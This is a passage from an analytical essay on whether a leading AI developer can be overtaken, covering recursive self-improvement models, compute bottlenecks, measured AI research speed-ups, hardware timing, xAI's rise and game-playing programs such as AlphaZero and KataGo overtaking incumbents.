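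The third input is the initial jump in the speed of software progress, which they put at between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. Running the model many times with different values gives these odds:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Allowing time to retrain each new model hardly changes the results.

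Over a year of recent progress, effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has risen about tenfold. At that pace, a rival six months behind has about a third as much effective compute as the leader. If three years of progress happened in one year, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about 30 times, and if ten years of progress did, the gap would be 100,000 times.

In the central case, most of the extra lead comes from the initial jump. The median values make p only 1.05, and if p stayed there, a 10% lead would grow to just 14% while the follower improved a thousandfold. A rival that automates its research six months later gets the same jump, and the gap then grows very little. Compounding matters more than the jump only towards the favourable end of the ranges. With r at 3.6 and λα at 0.6, p would be 1.43, and the 10% lead would become 45-fold over the same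 thousandfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on λ, so even a precise estimate of r would leave the rate of divergence uncertain.

### Whether each model does enough to produce the next

Full automation has not arrived, but people and AI already do research together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such a mixed loop would sustain its own acceleration. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

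- the returns to research, r
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

A better algorithm then makes AI more capable, and that AI adds enough research effort to speed up progress further, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because output and effort grow equally fast: the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, while research staff and compute for experiments roughly triple. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Tenfold more effective compute adds about 15 points, so gaining one point takes a roughly 15% improvement in algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, that improvement requires 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration if one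 extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which makes both, would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

No study has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the previous two years. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point. Meeting the condition over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

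The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of research. But the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

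The 15% threshold is also uncertain, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not a reliable safety margin. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If heavy use of AI now makes research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

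If 9% per point is right, a head start in algorithms fades, but an advantage in resources grows. Each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of nearly 0.6%, then another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of a little over twice the original gain. A newcomer that permanently had twice the incumbent's staff and chips would eventually reach about five times the incumbent's algorithmic efficiency, compared with twice without the loop. A loop below the threshold therefore helps the developer with more resources, even if that developer started later.

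Self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Suppose a training run divides its computing equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. However good AI becomes at that process, the computing needed for the run can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends when the process that AI cannot improve takes up nearly all the computing. They also think AI could get rapidly better at research with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at most economically useful work. An incumbent whose AI improved in this way would have a growing lead in AI research and a much smaller one elsewhere.

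### Can AI labour replace experiments?

A company that automates research can run more automated researchers whenever its software improves, but it has the same number of chips until it buys more. If every new idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can replace compute with labour. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and explosive growth requires only that λ/β > 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AIs are added. Explosive growth would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly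 implausible. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that σ is exactly 1, which is why it gives labour only partial weight.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labor are good substitutes.

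They then repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many experiments the company could run at nearly the size of the largest models, since researchers may need experiments that large to improve those models. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

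The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the size of an experiment grew. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if staff couldn't replace them.

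Both estimates have serious weaknesses. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero "badly wrong". The estimate of 2.58 is doubtful because it uses raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The data therefore leave open whether limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

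Forethought argues that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so a company can run more of them on the same number of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this gain disappears if the company also uses the algorithms to train more powerful models, because experiments near the new frontier need as much compute as before. The company could instead run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change Whitfill and Wu's condition, so AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to escape the bottleneck this way.

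AI seems to be getting better at research decisions. In Favaro and Clark's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers at such decisions 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (judging which ideas are worth testing) on tasks with checkable answers. Better choices should waste fewer experiments, but these comparisons do not measure how much compute that saves. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* expected to work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

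Another bottleneck arises if new algorithms pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If better algorithms depend on scale, a company with a fixed supply of chips will eventually find ideas it cannot use. But developers may have found this kind of algorithm mainly because they expected more compute every year and so went looking for it.

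This dispute affects a newcomer's chances of overtaking the incumbent. If experiments are the bottleneck, the incumbent's better AI gives it only a modest advantage, and a newcomer with more chips can overtake it. If labour can replace experiments, better AI helps the incumbent get more from every chip, and the newcomer would need many more chips to catch up.

### Measurements of the speed-up

Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work vary widely, as a comparison by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shows. At the low end, a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI makes all AI research labour 1.7 times as fast. In Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, the average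 estimate was 4 times, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Staff may overestimate their gains, but that would explain the rise only if their bias had grown sharply in those months.

Multiplying the number or speed of workers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with its median values, four times as many workers make software progress about 1.5 times as fast, and workers who think four times as fast make it twice as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall speed-up is between 1.25 and 1.5 times.

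METR investigated Anthropic with extensive access to the company and published its estimate in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottlenecks or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of the public report. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, from which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

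Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

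Further automation could raise these figures quickly, because the possible speed-up rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks. If AI does 25% of the work and people take as long as before on the rest, research is at most a third faster. If AI does 90% of the work, research can be up to ten times as fast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the speed of that scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given even odds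 that it would happen before 2029. METR's estimate was the main reason for the change, so the new forecast depends heavily on one investigation of one company.

METR's figure is much stronger evidence that AI speeds up research than that the loop sustains its own acceleration. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout the period, but Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about what would happen if that growth stopped. In principle, AI could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more. Measuring the effect across a series of models would be a better test. If each new point on the Epoch index adds a larger percentage to research productivity than the one before, the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish the data needed to check this.

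### When rivals have the same loop

Doubling the pace of research helps an incumbent most while its rivals still work at the old pace. Suppose the incumbent is six months ahead and AI doubles its speed in January. By July it has made a year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, and the follower has made six months' worth, so the gap has doubled to a year's worth. But the follower has now reached the level at which the incumbent's AI began to speed up research. If AI then doubles the follower's speed too, the gap stops growing. The follower is still six months behind in calendar time, since it needs six months at its new speed to reach the incumbent's current level.

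The gap would keep growing if each advance brought another speed-up, because the incumbent would always get it first. It would also grow if the follower had a weaker loop, perhaps because it had less compute to run AI researchers or was slower to test their work and use the results. METR's estimate for Anthropic and Anthropic's own figures don't measure how the company's loop compares with its rivals'. A 1.7-fold speed-up at every developer would leave the calendar lags between them unchanged.

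The follower may not have to wait for its own AI to improve. Burtsev points out that laboratories sometimes have access to the same models or tools, and that they learn from one another's research and recruit from the same pool of people. An incumbent that sells its best coding model may speed up its competitors' research along with its own. Keeping the model for internal use prevents this, but the incumbent gives up the revenue, and rivals may still build something similar.

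In one of Burtsev's three illustrative sets of rivals, closed laboratories share little, and the strongest starts exactly at the threshold where small improvements begin to compound. The laboratories slowly draw apart, and the leader takes about six years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In another, every laboratory is below the threshold on its own and the group puts in 20% less effort, but improvements pass freely between them. The first laboratory then reaches superintelligence less than three years after AGI. On these assumptions, an incumbent that keeps its discoveries to itself widens its lead, but it may improve more slowly than if it shared them.

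## Overtaking with more compute

A newcomer can buy chips that did not exist when the incumbent started. As long as the same money buys a faster machine every year, the newcomer's faster machine makes up for the late start on a long enough task.

### When waiting pays

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers a researcher with a fixed budget and one large calculation to do. The researcher can buy a computer and start today, or "slack" for a while and buy a better one. The paper works out how long the calculation must be for slacking to finish it sooner. It is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It assumes a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

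Suppose that speed doubles every d months and that the job would take T months on a computer bought today. After a wait of s months the new computer is 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the job finishes

F(s) = s + T × 2^(−s/d)

months from now. A longer wait increases the first term and shrinks the second. For a very short wait, each month of delay cuts the computing time by T × ln 2/d months, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Waiting therefore pays only if this saving is more than one month, which means

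T > d/ln 2

With an 18-month doubling time, the threshold is about 26 months. A job that would take less than that finishes earliest if the researcher starts immediately. For a longer job, setting the derivative of F to zero gives the best wait, (d/ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2/d). The job then takes exactly d/ln 2 months on the new machine, so the best plan for any job above the threshold is to wait until a new computer could do it in about 26 months.

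Take a job that would need five years on today's computer:

| Months before starting | Speed of the computer | Months of computing | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 37.8 | 49.8 |
| 22 | 2.3 | 25.7 | 47.7 |
| 36 | 4 | 15 | 51 |
| 51 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 59.4 |

Waiting almost two years before starting is best, and finishes the job a year earlier than starting immediately. A newcomer could start more than four years after the incumbent and still finish first. The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly for smaller jobs. In Gottbrath and colleagues' example, a job of 41.2 months, the best wait is a year, which saves only about three months.

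This happened to astronomers. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a parallel computer built specially for studying stars. Soon after it was finished, processors were four times as fast, and a new machine with only 16 of them could have matched it at a lower price.

Starships raise the same problem. Voyagers who expect faster ships later have a reason to wait, since a later crew may pass them and settle the destination first. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the "wait calculation". Kennedy's example is a trip of about six light years to Barnard's Star, with growth of 1.4% a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as putting the best departure about 635 years in the future, for a journey of 145 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) gives a smaller total for the wait and the journey, a minimum of about 712 years from 2006.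 On either figure, a crew that left today at today's speeds would arrive long after the later crew.

Waiting helps only while progress continues. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same rule to scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Spacecraft have a firmer limit, the speed of light. In Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), the growth in speed must slow as ships approach that limit, so no later ship can overtake one that is already travelling above a certain speed. Likewise, an AI developer that starts when chips have almost stopped improving is unlikely to be overtaken because a rival has newer chips, although the rival could still buy more of them.

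### Whether an AI can upgrade on the way

Both calculations assume that the early starter cannot upgrade on the way. The researcher keeps the first computer until the job is done, and the crew cannot fit new engines during the flight. If the early starter can upgrade, it finishes first. Suppose it begins the five-year job at once and, after 22 months, buys the same new computer as the newcomer. The remaining work would take 38 months at the old computer's speed, but the new one does it in about 16. The early starter therefore finishes 38 months after it began, more than nine months before the newcomer. If it could always use the latest machine, it would need only 31 months.

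An incumbent that spent its whole budget on the first computer can't buy the second, even though nothing technical prevents an upgrade. A developer that rents its computing power can switch more easily, unless it has signed a long lease.

An AI developer can move most of what it has built to new chips without much trouble. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which the developer can copy to a new data centre and run once engineers have adapted the software. The company's data, code and experimental results move too, and it can run its next experiments on the new chips from the first day. An AI that runs its own research could also move to new chips, whereas a starship already in flight can't switch to a faster engine.

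A large training run is harder to move. A developer that wants a bigger model or a different internal design usually has to train from the beginning, and loses most of the computation that went into the old model. But the incumbent can still save some of the work, because developers regularly store copies of a model during training and can resume from one on other hardware. In a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who estimates training costs, guesses from published data that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue training older models this way instead of starting over each time.

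Training runs are also short enough that a developer is rarely stuck with an old one for long. If chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute. The run length above which it is better to wait then falls from 26 months to about nine. A developer planning a run of a year or more should wait, but one planning a three-month run should start now. A newcomer that starts when the three-month run ends gets about 1.4 times as much effective compute for the same money. That could put its model ahead for a while, but the incumbent's next run will also use the new chips and methods.

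The incumbent's older chips are still useful after it buys new ones, but at present growth rates they give it only a small advantage. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. When a company's spending quadruples annually, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of everything it has ever spent on compute. Recent chips also provide more computing power per dollar, so a newcomer that matched Anthropic's spending for that one year would have bought about four-fifths as much computing power as Anthropic had in its entire history.

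An early start in hardware gives little protection. The cost of entry gives much more, because a newcomer would need close to $40 billion a year to match Anthropic's current rate of spending, and would have to find that money before it had a product to sell. An established rival can overtake the leader if its spending grows faster. A developer that spends half as much as the leader would catch up in about two years and five months if its spending grew fourfold a year while the leader's grew threefold.

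### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

Cheaper compute helps everyone who buys it, including the company already ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance. A small developer can therefore afford to match last year's best model just as the largest developer moves on to a better one.

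In one example, a large investor, a middling company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the middling company and eventually the individual. By then the two larger spenders are well beyond that capability. The order never changes, so cheaper compute lets a newcomer reach any fixed level of capability but does not let it overtake an incumbent that spends more.

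Pilz and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions, and most of the changes favoured the incumbent. The largest developers were increasing their spending fastest. They also had methods that others lacked. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. In a footnote, they add that recursive self-improvement might widen the gap further. The main exception is when useful performance has a ceiling, which lets smaller developers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has barely improved them since.

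Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that something like this ceiling applies to language models in general. Their measure is *loss*, the average error a model makes when predicting the next piece of text. Experiments show that loss falls as a power of training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction takes a much larger increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared a "meek" developer, which spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leading developer that starts at the same level and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the 1.4-fold and 2.8-fold annual gains in chips and algorithms used above. Their equations give these gaps:

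| Years after the start | Leader's compute relative to the meek developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 110 billion | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing enormously. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks after about nine years.

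The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had come very close to the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But they compared models by the price of running them, and a customer who can run a good model cheaply can't necessarily build one. For training, they had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute, and the data were inconclusive, with the gap seeming either constant or growing. They were also unsure whether their result held for models that learn by trial and error, which can acquire skills beyond those in human text, or for direct contests, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

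A year later, some of the same researchers narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 operations increases that double logarithm by only about 0.7.

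The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the follower's in 2%. They score 99% and 98% on single steps, but the leader's model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without error, while the follower's has the same chance of completing only 34. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in single-step scores shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, but the gap in the number of steps grows from about 35 to nearly 350. Under the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

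The length of the chain seems the better measure for competition through improvement, because a research project involves many dependent steps and there is no obvious maximum to how much research an AI can do. This weakens the case that small developers will catch up where it matters most. Even on a measure with a limit, the developer with less compute only approaches the leader and never passes it. Fogelson and colleagues note that if only rank counts, as when a customer buys the single best model, the leader can keep winning however narrow the gap becomes.

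The argument in *Meek Models* also applies to a newcomer that hopes to overtake the incumbent by spending more on compute. If 70 times the compute reduces loss only modestly, the newcomer would gain as little from it as the incumbent would.

### Compute and algorithms

Recent evidence suggests that the size of the training run explains less of the progress in AI than many people thought. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 in 2023. If Anthropic's training runs had grown fivefold a year from that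 level, as was typical from 2010 to 2022, they would have passed 10^27 by 2026.

Kaplan's comparison of individual models, with figures given in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), shows this more directly. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss after pretraining, about 0.90 on OpenAI's scale, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 was better pretrained, with a clearly lower loss of 0.876, but scored only 137, below o1 and o3, which made better use of reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved, from 130 to 140, with hardly any change in loss.

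A run of 10^26 operations should cost somewhat under $200 million, roughly estimated from the price of computing in *Meek Models*, adjusted to 2026. That is about 2% of what Anthropic now spends in a quarter. Many companies could afford it, but they would still need to know what Anthropic knows. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the leader keeps its methods secret, a newcomer whose methods are two years old needs nine times as much compute to train an equally good model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but says compute remains an important foundation for AI development, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

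Compute matters in part because developers use it to discover the algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines labour and research compute much as Davidson and Houlden do, making software progress proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

On this model, a newcomer with ten times the incumbent's research compute and equally productive staff would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. If AIs did the research and ran on the same chips, the labour term would also rise, increasing the advantage. Tadepalli argues that AI directly caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, because the company has also greatly expanded its research compute. The exponents are assumptions, and how far experiments limit automated research is still in dispute. But Kaplan's finding is about the compute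 that goes into the final model, and a company could use very little compute there and a great deal on the thousands of experiments before it.

Some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. When such a method becomes public, whoever has the most compute gains the most from it. That is usually the incumbent, but a newcomer with a larger cluster can gain more from the incumbent's published ideas than the incumbent does.

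### xAI

xAI is the clearest example of a newcomer that reached the frontier by spending heavily. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established laboratories. Its first models were well behind the leading ones. In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a cluster of AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee. By xAI's account, it had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92.

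xAI trained its third model, Grok 3, on Colossus, and said that it had used ten times as much compute as earlier leading models. When the company released Grok 3 in February 2025, it went straight to the top of LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. xAI had needed less than two years to get there. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was sharing first place about two weeks later, and in late March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro moved some 40 points ahead. That July, Grok 4 came first on an index of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, three points ahead of its nearest rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly passed it in August, after about four weeks.

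These short leads were only over publicly available models. OpenAI had announced results for its unreleased o3 model two months before Grok 3 came out. The rankings also measure different things, and ranking first on one does not show that xAI had the best research or the best internal system.

At the recent pace of growth in effective compute, a single tenfold advantage should give a newcomer a lead of about a year if it then makes no further gains. xAI led for only weeks, plausibly because it started behind in methods and used most of its extra compute to catch up. Its rivals were also building their own clusters, and Colossus did not stop them from buying the same chips.

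SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. As of December 2026 it still develops frontier models, but the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

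## Overtaking with a new architecture or training method

xAI's rivals could buy the same kind of chips, and within weeks they had caught up. A better method is harder to buy, because until someone publishes or leaks it, only its inventors know how it works. It might be a new *architecture* (the internal design of a neural network) or a new way of training one. But engineers have usually spent years tuning the old method, which may still be improving when the new one first appears.

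### When the curves cross

Suppose that both methods improve at steady exponential rates. The new one starts g doublings behind the old one, which gains m doublings a year, while the new one gains n. If n is larger than m, the new method draws level after

g/(n − m) years

A new method that starts 64 times worse than the old one is six doublings behind. If it gains three doublings a year and the old one gains one, it catches up in three years, even though the old method becomes eight times as good in that time. Starting a thousand times worse adds only two more years. If the old method is approaching a ceiling, its doubling rate falls over time and the new method catches up sooner.

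With neural networks, the slope that matters is often the one against compute. Suppose the old method's error rate is C^(−0.05) and the new one's is 2 × C^(−0.1), where C is training compute in some convenient unit. The factor of 2 puts the new method behind at first, but its errors fall faster as compute grows. In general, two error curves aC^(−α) and bC^(−β), with b above a and β above α, cross at

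C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

In this example, C* is 2^20, or about a million units.

| Compute | Old method's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand units | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A million units | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A billion units | 0.35 | 0.25 |

At a billion units of compute, the old method would need a thousand times as much compute to match the new one. But a laboratory that compared the two at a thousand units would reject the new one. Small experiments are also a poor guide to where the new method overtakes the old one. If the new method's exponent is 0.075 instead of 0.1, the curves cross at a trillion units instead of a million.

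A new method can overtake an old one without a newcomer overtaking the incumbent, because the incumbent can switch methods. Suppose the newcomer has a hundred thousand units of compute, the incumbent has ten million, and the new method outperforms the old one only above a threshold between those amounts. The new method is then better for the incumbent and worse for the newcomer, even if the newcomer invented it. To overtake with such a method, the newcomer needs enough compute to pass the threshold, and the incumbent must be unaware of the method or slow to switch.

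### Go programs that taught themselves

Game-playing programs provide the clearest record of new methods overtaking old ones, because the programs can be compared by playing each other. In Go, handwritten knowledge had never worked well. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that no scientist had found good rules of thumb for judging a position, so programs had to learn from data. Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. That version, known as AlphaGo Lee, had taken several months to train.

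AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself. Its neural network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games more closely. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop like the ones discussed earlier, but a limited one, because it improved the program's play without changing the learning procedure DeepMind had written.

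AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

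DeepMind had the strongest Go program in the world and overtook it with another of its own, which was trained without the human games used to train the first.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess had a much stronger incumbent in Stockfish, a free program that volunteers had been improving for years. It had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest between chess programs. Stockfish scored a position by adding up handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its alpha-beta search examined tens of millions of positions a second and skipped lines of play that it could prove were no better than one it had already found.

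DeepMind adapted AlphaGo Zero into a more general program, AlphaZero, and gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports how long AlphaZero took to pass the best existing programs and how it did in 100-game matches after full training.

| Game | Program passed during training | Training time needed | Opponent in the match | Wins, draws, losses |
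|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and another 64 to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one chip. The times also exclude the earlier research on Go that produced the method. Still, once DeepMind had the method, it needed four hours of training to overtake the product of decades of work on chess.

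The chess match was not entirely fair to Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Both programs also got exactly a minute for each move, although Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend longer on difficult ones. In 2018, DeepMind published a larger match with more memory and normal tournament timing. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its margin was about 50 points on the Elo scale, which converts results into ratings, compared with about 100 in the first match. AlphaZero was clearly stronger, but its lead was modest. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, so even a large improvement in play changes the score only slightly.

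AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero needed far fewer because its network was much better at choosing which lines to examine. It also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, and Silver and colleagues wrote that this called into question the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess.

### Cheaper copies of a published method

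DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published the method, and others rebuilt the program. Facebook trained its Go version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics chips (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then described KataGo, a program that became stronger than ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the computing.

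Several changes produced this gain. AlphaZero's network learns only who won from a whole game, which gives little information about which parts of the board it misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point, so training can correct specific misjudgements. KataGo searches thoroughly on a minority of moves and quickly on the rest, which lets it play many more practice games for the same money. It also starts with a small network and moves to larger ones during training.

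KataGo also brought back some of the specialised knowledge that AlphaZero had succeeded without, and this made learning more efficient. Its ownership and score predictions make sense only in Go, and Wu found that a few handwritten inputs still helped noticeably.

Like an early start in hardware, Facebook's large investment gave little lasting protection. KataGo became the strongest freely available Go program, and its developers have kept improving it.

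### How Stockfish recovered

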